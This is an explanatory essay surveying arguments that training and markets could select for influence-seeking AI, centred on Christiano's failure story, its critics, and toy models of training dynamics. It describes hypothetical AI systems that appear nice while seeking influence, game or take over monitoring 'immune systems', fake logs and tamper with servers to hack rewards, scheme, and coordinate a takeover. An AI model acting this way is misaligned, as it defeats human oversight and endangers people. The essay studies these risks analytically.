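# Selection for influence-seeking in gradual AI failure stories

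## What does it mean for power-seeking to be selected rather than planned?

In writing on AI risk, influence-seeking means behavior that tends to preserve and expand a system's own control over what happens. Researchers worry that an AI system with enough control over money, computers, institutions or weapons might use that control against people's wishes when people could no longer take it back. A system that nobody built to seek influence might do so for either of two reasons. It could work out that power would help it reach some goal. Or the process that produced it could have kept the systems that gained influence and dropped or altered the rest, much as natural selection produced many organisms that are good at surviving, most of which do not plan. Some accounts of gradual AI failure, in which people lose control during ordinary commercial use, rely heavily on selection.

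### How training produces behavior

A neural network is a very large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that represent a text, an image or the state of a game, and computes, through many layers of arithmetic, numbers that represent the next word or move. Its output for a given input depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large language model has billions of them. Programmers write a training objective, which is the score used to decide which changes to the system to keep. A computer then searches for parameters that score well, so programmers don't set them by hand. This search produces the system's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into actions.

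The standard method of search is gradient descent. Suppose that the score measures error, so that lower is better, and call it L. For every parameter the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and how steeply. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. The computer then shifts all the parameters a small way downhill at once:

new parameters = old parameters − η × ∇L

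Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. The computer repeats the step with a new batch of examples each time, often many thousands of times. The formula has no term for what the network is trying to do, or for whether it is trying to do anything.

Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to repeated trial and reward. The system tries something, without a right answer to copy, and receives a number as its reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A programming agent might earn 1 when its code passes a set of tests and 0 when the code fails, and after enough attempts it writes code that passes more often. The reward is the same however the code passes, so two policies that do equally well on the tests get equal scores, even if one would behave quite differently in a situation that never came up in training.

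Calling this "selection" stretches the word a little, because gradient descent usually edits one network rather than picking among many, as a breeder does with animals. But of the small edits available, it makes the ones that should improve the score. Developers then choose which finished versions to release and build on, and customers choose among those released. Selection pressure means any systematic tendency, in training, deployment or a market, to keep and spread some variants more than others.

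### The planner and the process

In the classic argument for power-seeking, an agent plans to gain power because power would help it achieve its goal. The agent is a maximizer, which means it chooses whatever it expects to best achieve one fixed goal. If that goal is making paperclips, the agent doesn't value power in itself. But money would let it buy wire, and it can't make paperclips if someone switches it off, so a capable maximizer would work out that it should gather resources and keep people away from the switch. An agent with a very different goal would reach much the same conclusion. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states it as the claim that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal across a wide range of final goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* quotes this statement in order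 to challenge how others use it.

According to the selection argument, training and markets keep what works. If gaining influence helps a system succeed, or comes along with traits that do, systems that gain influence will accumulate, whether or not any of them ever reasoned about power.

Two texts made this argument well known. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued that a search through policies that understand the world well enough may find some that seek influence, and that these will score well because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. He feared that they would be very hard to root out, and that humans could permanently lose control after some shock to a heavily automated world. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) considered a population of AI systems that competing companies and militaries adapt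 and copy. He concluded that the most influential systems will likely be selfish, meaning they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

### Selection for and selection of

Both arguments depend on a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. He illustrated it with a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of perforated discs. The holes get smaller further down, so when somebody shakes the cylinder, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same color, and the smallest are green in the retelling in *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016). The toy therefore selects balls that are both small and green, but they get through because they are small. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* the green balls, but selection *for* smallness and not for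 greenness.

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than the alternatives present in the population. There is selection of a trait when individuals with it do better on average, for whatever reason. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) explains that we can tell the two apart by asking what would have happened if the traits had not occurred together. Suppose a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls are green. A large green ball would have stuck at the top, and a small ball of another color would have dropped through, so the sieve selects for small size and not for green.

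A training run is like the cylinder, with the training objective as the holes. One policy scores well because it does the task as its developers intended. Another scores well because it seeks influence and a good score is, for now, the way to get some. Its influence-seeking corresponds to the color green. Training lets both policies through, so there is selection for a high score, and there may also be selection of an influence-seeking policy.

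The comparison is imperfect, because being green does nothing for a ball, whereas the pursuit of influence produces the good score in the policy just described. Whether that amounts to selection *for* influence-seeking depends on the competing policies, because Sober's definition is comparative. Influence-seeking is an advantage over a policy that makes no effort at the task, but not over an equally capable policy that simply does its job. In the second case, it at best persists alongside the traits that are selected for. Some settings also reward influence itself, such as a simulated economy that rewards an agent for amassing resources, or a real market in which a product keeps its customers because it has become hard to replace, and selection there would favor influence directly.

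Luque's more general complaint about the toy is that selection does not have to remove anything. He replaces it with a simulation in which each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation, each red ball makes one, and no ball ever dies. Starting from one of each, the sixth generation has 243 blue balls and 32 red ones. This is a better picture of a market, where an AI system can lose its share of decisions to a rival while its own user base is still growing. The toy also misleads about training, because a sieve leaves the balls unchanged while gradient descent reshapes the network. An argument about training therefore has to explain how influence-seeking got into the network as well as why it stayed.

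### Three ways for an AI system to end up with power

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes three possibilities: AI systems might pursue power as a means to other goals, pursue it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming at it, for example because humans gave it to them. Ngo takes the term "influence-seeking" from Christiano and applies it only to systems of the first two kinds. Christiano uses the term more loosely, since his examples of influence-seeking patterns include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

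A selection process could produce any of the three, while the classic argument covers only power as a means. Selection adds the most to that argument when power is sought for its own sake. Humans are the obvious precedent, since evolution gave people a drive toward power. Ngo points out that this drive makes it hard to say how much human power-seeking comes from reasoning about what power is good for. Our species took over the planet without anyone planning it across centuries, because many individuals each extended their own reach a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. If training rewarded AI systems for gaining control in enough different settings, they might acquire a similar drive with as little reasoning behind it.

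Selection could also give an AI power that it has no drive to gain. Ngo imagines an agent that plays the stock market very well but doesn't understand how this affects society. Investors who reward returns would give it more and more capital, and the agent would not need to represent capital as something to keep. Hendrycks deliberately includes such cases, saying that when an AI automates a task and leaves a person jobless, this is often selfish behavior without any intent. It is doubtful whether "power-seeking" is still the right word for this, but the loss of control could be just as real.

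Selection may also produce systems that seek power as a means to other goals. Training on long, open-ended tasks probably favors policies that plan, and a planner with the right kind of goals may conclude that power would be useful. In this case, selection explains how the planner arose, but the classic instrumental convergence argument is still needed to explain why it seeks power. The selection argument therefore inherits any flaws in that argument.

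### What each argument has to show

Anyone who argues that AI systems will plan to seek power has to explain what kind of agent would do so. The system would need goals that power helps achieve, and not every goal is like that. A system concerned only with answering the current question, or one that follows fixed rules whatever the outcome, has little use for power. The system would also have to recognize that power would help, and act on this even when it leads to something extreme. Ngo thinks it is unclear whether advanced AI will be like this. In his view, goal-directed agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop, and it will not appear unless it is selected for. The relevant evidence is theoretical work on which goals make power useful, and whatever researchers can learn about the goals of actual systems.

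Someone who argues from selection can leave much of this open but has to explain the selection process. Influence-seeking variants have to arise, and training, testing or the market has to reward them, or at least not penalize them. The variants then have to persist through later rounds of retraining and replacement, and through efforts to remove them. These are factual claims about particular processes, and they don't follow from the truism that whatever is good at spreading will spread.

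Biologists support claims that a trait was selected for by counting survivors and by looking for the environmental cause of the difference in survival. Bernard Kettlewell, who studied the peppered moth, measured whether dark moths died more often than light ones. He also compared how the two fared against predators on trees darkened by pollution and on trees that were not. Counting alone would not have told him which trait mattered. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, there cannot be selection for one and not the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that scientists separate such traits all the time by intervening. For example, a heart both pumps blood and makes noise, and muffling the noise in some animals while stopping the pumping in others would show which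 of the two keeps an animal alive. An equivalent for AI would be to train otherwise identical systems in settings where gaining control raises the score, leaves it unchanged or lowers it, and then compare how much the resulting systems seek influence.

There may be selection pressure toward influence-seeking even if influence-seeking isn't becoming more common. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* discusses an example from Sober in which one type of animal is more vulnerable to disease, another is more vulnerable to predators, and the two dangers exactly balance. Neither type becomes more common, even though both dangers are causing selection. Similarly, customers' demand for obedient products could offset a real pressure toward influence-seeking in an AI market, but only for as long as that demand lasted. The example also shows that a pressure toward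 influence-seeking doesn't guarantee its spread, since something else may cancel that pressure.

Selection arguments have a practical advantage because people can test much of them on existing systems and markets. This advantage is limited for Christiano's argument, which applies to policies that understand the world well enough to treat a good score as a route to influence. A reassuring result from a system that lacks this understanding is weak evidence about a system that has it.

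## How does Christiano's 2019 story get from training to loss of control?

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* as an alternative to the familiar picture of one malicious AI that surprises its makers and overpowers everyone else. He assumed that companies and governments would already be using AI widely, and asked what would go wrong if nobody had solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

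In Part I of the essay, trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, but poorly for what they really care about, such as preventing crime. Machine learning widens this gap. As institutions hand more decisions to systems that pursue measurable goals, the world becomes too complicated for people to follow, and they gradually lose the ability to steer it. Part II adds systems that seek influence, and with them the loss of control can be sudden.

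### The argument in steps

Part II runs roughly as follows:

1. Training searches through a huge number of policies and keeps refining the ones that score well on the training objective.
2. If AI keeps progressing, some of these policies will understand the world in detail and adapt what they do in order to achieve particular goals.
3. The search may happen upon a policy that seeks influence. Such a policy would score well, because a good score is a way to gain influence: developers deploy the systems that score well.
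4. Training therefore doesn't remove the policy, and developers deploy it.
5. In use, it gains more influence by making itself useful and looking harmless.
6. People try to give responsibility only to systems that seem nice. Seeming nice then becomes the best way to gain influence, so influence-seeking systems seem nice too.
7. Society comes to depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together.
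8. Influence-seeking systems now stand to gain more from the aftermath of a breakdown than from continued good behavior. A shock sets off a chain of failures, and people never regain control.

Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would come across influence-seeking policies that understand the world this well. It seemed very plausible to him that influence-seeking would turn up by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would turn up almost every time, even if developers made a serious effort to steer training away from it. In the comments under the essay, he added that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Part II therefore describes how things would go wrong if they did, which he thought less likely than not.

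### Influence-seeking that nobody specified

Part II is easily mistaken for a restatement of the classic argument, in which an AI seeks influence as a means to whatever goal its developers specified. A commenter, John Maxwell, read it this way and objected, citing a video of an AI system playing a boat-racing game. The boat ignores the race and collects power-ups because they earn it points. Maxwell reasoned that an influence-seeking boat should instead finish the race properly, so that its supervisors would trust it and leave the game running. He doubted that a more detailed model of the world would change the boat's behavior, since manipulating a simulated supervisor doesn't produce simulated power-ups.

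Christiano replied that his main worry was instead influence-seeking that emerges inside a system through selection within the process, with randomness at the lowest level. The essay links this to "optimization daemons", an older term for goal-pursuing processes that arise unplanned inside another search. Another commenter asked whether the danger would remain if the specified goal firmly penalized gaining influence. Vlad Mikulik answered that a system may pursue a different goal from the one training selects for, so it might still seek influence because its own goal allows it.

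Christiano's reply deals with the boat example, since a boat that knows nothing of its supervisors is not the kind of policy he had in mind. But "selection within that process" could mean two things. Whole policies might compete for a good score, as in the numbered steps, or smaller patterns inside one large system might compete for control over what that system does. The second idea is harder to apply to a single neural network. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score, so training would not strengthen a part of the network that enlarged its own role without improving the score. The idea fits a company or a market better, because a pattern there can grow simply by gathering money or staff.

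### Immune systems

Christiano uses the term "immune systems" for attempts to suppress influence-seeking behavior, which could include safety tests, audits, monitoring software or a police force. He argues that they work only while the suppressor has some kind of epistemic advantage, meaning it knows or understands something the influence-seeker doesn't. For example, a bank clerk who steals from an account risks being caught if he doesn't know which accounts the auditor will check. If he works out how the auditor chooses them, he can steal from the others, and the clean audit may even help him get promoted.

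Careless testing could do harm in the same way. Christiano expected an influence-seeking system to game whatever standard people applied, so a weak test for niceness would give more influence to the systems best at passing it. Once such systems could outthink the immune system, they could evade it and perhaps take it over. People might respond by automating the immune system, and they would have to if AI had become more sophisticated than they were. But if they built it with machine learning, training could produce influence-seeking there too.

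Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, gave an example of how correction can go wrong. Suppose an AI system disables a server, and a person notices and gives it a low reward. Training might then produce a system that avoids misbehaving, or one that makes sure nobody ever gives its misbehavior a low reward. Both systems avoid the low reward, and Christiano said it was very unclear which one gradient descent would produce. This thought experiment shows only that the feedback is consistent with both outcomes, and experiments would be needed to find out how often each occurs.

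The claim about epistemic advantage is plausible, but a suppressor can have such an advantage without being cleverer overall. Developers can run the same system thousands of times, keep some tests secret and inspect the network's internal workings. An auditor can't do any of this with a clerk. Some pressures against influence-seeking also don't require detecting it. Jan Kulveit suggested in the comments that influence-seeking patterns may take more computation than straightforward ones, so training systems to use less computation would partly suppress them. He thought something similar might help keep human minds stable, though he didn't know whether it would work at any scale.

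Automated monitoring also fails only if the monitors themselves go wrong. Christiano said in his talk that in the hopeful futures too, good AI keeps bad AI in check and AI systems acting together could take over, but there they wouldn't want to. So an automated immune system isn't bound to fail, but people would have to know they could trust it before relying on it.

### One network or a whole economy

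Christiano said that his concern depends on some process creating many patterns capable of sophisticated reasoning about the world, some of which seek influence, and not on a detailed story about modern machine learning. The reasoning might take place in one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. The process of trial and error might be gradient descent or engineers adjusting an automated company to make it perform better.

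Suppose a company uses separate AI systems to set prices, negotiate contracts and write to regulators, and its managers keep whatever changes raise profits. Some of those changes may make customers unable to leave or regulators reluctant to act. The company as a whole would then behave like something that protects and extends its own position, even though the managers never asked for this and no single system needs to have planned it.

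Christiano thought it might help to avoid end-to-end optimization, in which developers tune a whole system to its final result without designing the steps in between. People could then understand and control the system's reasoning more easily. But he argued that once influence-seeking patterns exist, a messy and distributed world gives them more opportunities.

This argument is general enough to apply outside AI. Tobias Baumann pointed out in a comment on the essay that people, companies and other organizations already seek influence, and that societies can usually keep this in check to some degree. Christiano replied that AI would make the problem worse because machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. This is a reason to expect more influence-seeking, but it doesn't explain why the existing checks would stop working. That part of his argument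 depends on his claim about immune systems. Courts and regulators can restrain companies partly because the people on both sides are about equally capable, and this would change if one side had much better AI.

### From scattered failures to a permanent one

In the early years of the story, influence-seeking systems earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that people will consult them more. Occasionally one fails spectacularly. An automated corporation might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to avoid being shut down after someone notices its bad behavior. People would broadly understand the danger, but they would struggle to estimate its size and protection might be expensive, so they might not act until they had a clear warning. Christiano worried that if they dealt well with the small failures, they might never get a medium-sized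 one to serve as that warning.

The turning point in Christiano's story comes when society could no longer recover from what he calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Backup systems protect people well when failures are independent. If ten systems each have a one in a hundred chance of failing in a given week, the chance that all ten independently fail in the same week is one in 10²⁰. If one shared fault causes all the failures, that chance is one in a hundred, and backups offer hardly any protection.

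Christiano expected the catastrophe to come when the world was already vulnerable, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A local shock would put a few automated systems into conditions unlike their training. Their failures would enlarge the shock and push more systems into unfamiliar conditions, while frightened people made mistakes of their own. Some systems would break because they couldn't handle the new situations, which could happen even with ordinary brittle software. Others would deliberately stop cooperating because they now had more to gain by doing so, and only this kind of failure requires influence-seeking. It also makes the outcome permanent, because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain after the disaster and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

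Humans could lose control without a visible disaster. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate, their leaders may keep formal authority while losing actual control. Military commanders might one day give an order and find that nothing happens, and their emergency response might fail for the same reason. In a December 2021 podcast interview, Christiano explained why people couldn't simply reverse the changes (Filan and Christiano, 2021). He said they would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves and would have no other options. The system could also clearly stop them. Almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would oppose a reversal, and he put the word in quotation marks because most of them would be machines.

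The word "influence" misled some early readers about how violent this could be. A Vox article took it to mean influence over people's opinions, and described machines that are very good at persuasion. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on AI risk, replied under the essay that it concerns systems that increase their own power and numbers, and that may use robot armies when they can gain power through conflict with humans. Christiano agreed, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. He preferred "influence" to "power" because he found it more specific.

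They still differed in emphasis. Shulman wanted readers to see that AI systems would end up controlling the means of force. Christiano accepted that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he expected failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to lose. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, thought a takeover could work mostly through persuasion and manipulation, and that much of any fighting would be between humans. Persuasion may therefore be one way for AI systems to gain influence, though "influence" covers far more than persuasion.

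### Would influential systems want a catastrophe?

In the comments under the essay, Richard Ngo questioned the final step. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and strengthen society's safeguards. He compared them to world leaders. If every world leader launched a coup at once, the world might not recover, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. The leaders would need some way to coordinate and to hold one another to their promises, even after the coups.

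Wei Dai, another regular writer on AI risk, offered several reasons why influential systems might prefer a catastrophe anyway. The systems might expect people to coordinate eventually and take back their lost influence. They might be able to seize human property during the chaos, or people might hand them more power to deal with the emergency. He also thought that strong coordination among the systems might be unnecessary. He described China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords at around the same time, as a correlated failure. In his view, most of today's leaders refrain from coups because a coup wouldn't serve their values better than the power they already have.

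Ngo replied that it depends on whether enough influence-seeking systems could coordinate to cause a catastrophe and profit from it while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Wei Dai asked whether the systems wouldn't eventually reach that level if nobody solved alignment. Ngo said probably, but he was very unsure. It would depend on factors such as whether attack or defense had the advantage, how many powerful systems were aligned, and how willing the others were to take risks. Wei Dai also pointed out that influence-seeking systems might leave people alone because they expected to win control of nearly everything anyway. He thought that would be almost as bad for humanity's long-term future.

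A later reviewer, niplav, added that each system would be tempted to act before its rivals did. Early attempts would alert people and give them time to respond. This is a serious difficulty for the story if the systems are independent and differ in ability, but less so if many of them share a design. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said he was imagining a failure across one class of AI systems, produced in a certain way, and not across all electronic devices. Systems from such a class might reach the same conclusion at the same moment without any agreement between them, so the similarity of the most important systems matters as much as their ambition.

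Ngo returned to the essay about a year later, looking for examples of influence-seeking agents that he could quote. He found the passages on the final breakdown too vague to tell him what to expect. They leave unclear whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irrecoverable, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He lowered his confidence in the scenario. Christiano had warned that any precise picture of the catastrophe would almost certainly be wrong, which is fair, but a story without such details is hard to test.

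### Hanson's objection from economics

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson treated Christiano's story as a principal-agent problem, a familiar problem that he thought Christiano had greatly exaggerated. In a principal-agent problem, a principal pays an agent to act on the principal's behalf but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can therefore earn an agency rent, which is extra income it would not get if the principal could see everything.

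An example shows where the rent comes from. Suppose a job costs an agent $10 worth of effort, and the project succeeds 80 percent of the time if he works and 40 percent of the time if he shirks. A principal who could watch him would pay $10 for the work. A principal who sees only the result, and can't fine him for failure, has to offer a bonus for success. Working raises the chance of earning the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $25 to cover the $10 of effort (40 percent of $25 is $10). An agent who works then expects to earn 80 percent of $25, or $20. His effort cost him $10, so the other $10 is his rent, and his intelligence plays no part in the calculation.

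Hanson found it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the work that agents do, so more capable AI would bring people greater benefits along with greater losses. He took Christiano to fear that the losses would grow so fast that people would end up catastrophically worse off, and he knew of no research on agency that supported this. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when more is hidden from the principal, when results are noisier and when agents can coordinate more easily, but they have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents.

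Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable advisers. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different must argue for that view.

Christiano replied that the standard models make the principal perfectly rational too, and that a principal who is less intelligent than the agent faces much the same problem as one who is less informed. In his revised example, the child suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because the child must then defer more and more to their own advisers to keep up. Hanson answered that some models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that they don't show huge additional rents. But Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found only two papers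 in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's, after searching extensively and consulting several contract theorists.

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his story implied enormous agency rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively richer and more influential, and people would suffer later if a conflict followed. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Carlier and Davidson gave the example of an employee who spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots her employer. The employer's loss is terrible, but it isn't an agency rent. Principal-agent research covers how much an agent can extract from the job, but it doesn't cover what the agent does with it afterwards.

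This answers Hanson's claim that the story conflicts with the economics, although Carlier and Davidson thought his reading was reasonable given Christiano's wording. It doesn't show that the story is true, because the research doesn't address whether AI systems would turn their wealth against people. Part II does assume hidden behavior and easy coordination, two of the conditions that Hanson said make agency harder. The research therefore gives the story some support, but only as a reason to expect larger rents.

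Better models could help estimate the size of those rents. This matters because Carlier and Davidson found that Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems would get rich through rents. Rents tend to rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor. Competition tends to lower them, and AI systems could compete fiercely because they are easy to copy. A system that its users switch off after each task may be unable to save anything for later. But results in this field depend heavily on the exact assumptions, so nobody can derive a general figure for AI from them.

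Most of these models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong objected that institutions might not be able to enforce anything against advanced AI. The case of Edward V of England gives this objection some support. He became king at twelve and within months lost the throne to the uncle who was supposed to protect him. But one case doesn't show that child rulers fare worse than adult ones, whose subordinates have also deposed them. Carlier and Davidson replied to Armstrong that people would promptly stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. That is reasonable when enforcement fails early and visibly, but in Part II enforcement appears to work until people depend on the systems too much to stop using them. Carlier and Davidson suggested that national leaders killed by their own guards may be a closer comparison for many AI risk scenarios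 than the usual economic cases.

### Christiano's later versions

Christiano later revised the story in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he called the latest in a long series of gradually improving stories. It is set in a world where inner alignment, which means getting a system to actually pursue the objective its developers trained it on, turns out to be a surprisingly small problem. He thus largely set aside the danger in Part II to see what could still go wrong. Compared with his best guess, he wrote, alignment in the story is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse.

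In a remark that a reader later copied under the 2019 essay, Christiano said that he counts the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes locked in. This makes influence-seeking more important to the story than the essay's division into two parts suggests, because people relying on bad measures could still notice their mistake and change course unless something was working to stop them.

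The 2023 talk describes two routes to takeover. One is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal. This closely matches the influence-seeking policy of Part II. The other is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by corrupting the measurements behind it. Christiano's examples start with flattering human raters and move on to writing code that breaks their tests. A system might then fake the logs, or tamper with a server so that nobody can find out what happened. In the most extreme example, AI systems together disempower humanity, and nobody can lower the reward. On this second route, a system could seize control even if its only goal were a high reward.

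He expected training to lead either to real good behavior or to misbehavior that people are unlikely to detect, rather than to move steadily through that series. Cruder tricks tend to get caught, which makes them mistakes for the system. He told the audience that if these problems are real, clear experimental evidence will probably appear before any disaster. That is more hopeful than the 2019 essay, in which people who were good at catching small failures might never get a warning large enough to act on.

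## How likely is training to produce and keep influence-seeking policies?

In Christiano's story, training finds a policy that seeks influence and keeps the policy because it scores well. Erich Grunewald, commenting under the essay, thought this sounded circular. He expected training to respond only to effects on the score, not on influence. Christiano replied with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could work out that scoring well now will lead to paperclips later and so score well, and gradient descent could then select it. The policy scores well because it expects to gain influence by doing so, and training keeps it because of the score, so the explanation isn't circular.

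Straightforward policies, which do the task as their developers intended, would also score well. Score-seeking policies, which pursue a high score whether or not it brings lasting influence, would too. If both kinds do as well as influence-seeking policies, the outcome depends on which of the three arises first and most easily. Christiano left that question open.

### What equal and unequal scores do

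A simple model from population biology shows how much the scores matter. Imagine a large population of AI systems, each following one policy. In every round, a policy's share of the population changes in proportion to its score:

next share = current share × (the policy's score ÷ the average score)

Biologists call this kind of rule a replicator equation. Suppose influence-seekers start at 1% of the population and all the other systems are straightforward.

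| Influence-seekers' score compared with the rest | Share at the start | After 100 rounds | After 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% higher | 1% | 6.8% | 79% |
| 2% lower | 1% | 0.13% | 0.002% |

Small differences in selection compound over time, so influence-seeking policies need only a small advantage to become dominant. They do need some advantage, though, and even a small handicap makes them very rare.

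A 2% advantage could easily come from mistakes in the scoring. Suppose a programming agent faces 100 tests, two of which wrongly reject correct code. A policy that writes correct code passes 98. A policy that writes whatever the tests accept passes all 100, which is about 2% more. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, make the general point that when the reward is flawed, the motives developers intended don't earn the highest possible score. Developers can narrow the gap by repairing the tests. They can also instruct the agent during training to do whatever the tests reward, so that following instructions loses no reward.

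But faulty tests help score-seekers just as much as influence-seekers. If the population starts with 98% straightforward systems, 1% score-seekers and 1% influence-seekers, and both minorities have the 2% advantage, then after 300 rounds each minority makes up about 44% of the population. Straightforward systems, the kind developers wanted, fall to about 11%.

### How one network differs from a population

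Developers usually train one network, which may contain several competing tendencies, and gradient descent doesn't follow the replicator equation exactly. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study a simplified network that mixes a fixed set of policies. Each policy has an adjustable strength, and a standard formula called softmax converts the strengths into shares, meaning how often each policy controls what the system does. Ordinary gradient training on the reward then changes each strength as follows:

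change in strength = step size × current share × (the policy's score − the average score)

The current share appears in this formula because training can only reinforce a policy when the policy acts. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (Geodesic Research, 2026) explains that when two policies beat the average by the same amount, the more common one acts more often, so training reinforces it more and it pulls ahead. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that among policies tied for the best score, the more common ones keep pulling ahead indefinitely, as long as some other policy does worse. They also proved that the share of every policy below the best score eventually shrinks to nothing.

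For example, suppose a system fails in 90% of its attempts and scores 0. In 9% it follows a straightforward policy and in 1% an influence-seeking one, and both score 1. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of straightforward to influence-seeking attempts would stay at nine to one, so influence-seeking would end up in almost 10% of attempts. Under the gradient rule, by the time failures have fallen to 1%, that ratio has grown to about 240 to one and influence-seeking has fallen to 0.4% of attempts. If the two policies' starting shares had been swapped, influence-seeking would have dominated by the same ratio.

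Rarity is also a much bigger obstacle under the gradient rule when a policy has a real advantage. If the rarer of two policies scores slightly better, starting it at 0.1% of attempts instead of 1% makes it take about 50% longer to reach half of all attempts under the replicator equation, and more than nine times as long under the gradient rule. Geodesic simulated a system that could solve 80% of its tasks honestly and could cheat successfully on all of them. When cheating started out rare enough, the system first learned to do the tasks honestly, but further training still pushed it toward cheating because cheating scored better. Starting out rare can therefore delay a better-scoring policy for a long time, but in this model it can't stop that policy permanently.

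These results depend on the training method. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the replicator equation returns if developers use the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the system's behavior rather than its parameters. Many developers also penalize a system for drifting from the model they started with. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models training with unreliable rewards, finds that even a tiny penalty of this kind leads to a stable mixture of good and bad answers, where otherwise one would eliminate the other. By the same reasoning, such a penalty could keep a rare influence-seeking tendency from taking over completely or disappearing.

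*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to converge on a single outcome to the usual goal of maximizing average reward. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that outcomes become common in proportion to their rewards. Two outcomes with equal rewards would become equally common, even if one was rare at first. This would preserve variety, but it would also remove the protection developers get when an unwanted outcome starts out rare.

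Chance also matters, because training works from a limited sample of attempts. If a tendency appears in one attempt in a thousand and training samples 64 attempts at a task, there is a 94% chance that none of them shows it. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with equal shares of two equally good policies often ended with different policies dominant, especially when the samples were small and the steps large. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an agent that usually succeeds with a key and seldom tries a hammer. Where the agent never tried the hammer, training generally made it even less likely to do so. In one run, though, its probability of switching to the hammer rose by 93 percentage points on a rule where it had never tried the hammer in training, presumably because it had learned to switch on other rules. So a rare tendency may vanish from one run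 and spread in another with an identical setup.

Some evidence suggests that real training resembles these models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted how behaviors would change during reinforcement learning from how common each one was beforehand and how much the reward favored it. This worked better than using initial frequency alone. The report fitted its learning constant to a single run and compared its predictions with results from 318 runs. But those results concern behavior that a grader can reward or penalize, and two policies can behave identically for different reasons. Geodesic also simulated that case, giving three systems different mixtures of aligned and misaligned motives that led to the same behavior in training. The systems' training records were indistinguishable, and it became clear which motive was dominant only in a new kind of situation.

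### Counting possible goals

If the starting share matters so much, it would help to know which motives are likely to be common when training begins to reward them. Christiano suggested that influence-seeking might be common, because many different goals could lead to it while the intended goal is a narrower target. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of this reasoning, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

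*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the argument in detail. It defines a schemer as an AI that does well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. If scheming is a good way to gain power, an AI could scheme in pursuit of almost any long-term goal that power would help it achieve, such as making paperclips or gaining scientific knowledge. The goals that would make an AI do well in training without scheming are much more specific, since they have to concern something like the task itself or the score.

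The chance that training produces a schemer depends on how easily training reaches each possible goal, as well as on how many of those goals would lead to scheming. Suppose there is one intended goal and 999 others that would lead to scheming. If each is equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. If training reaches the intended goal 10,000 times as easily as any one of the others, the chance falls to about 9%. Nobody knows the real figures, and we can't work them out from the number of goals alone.

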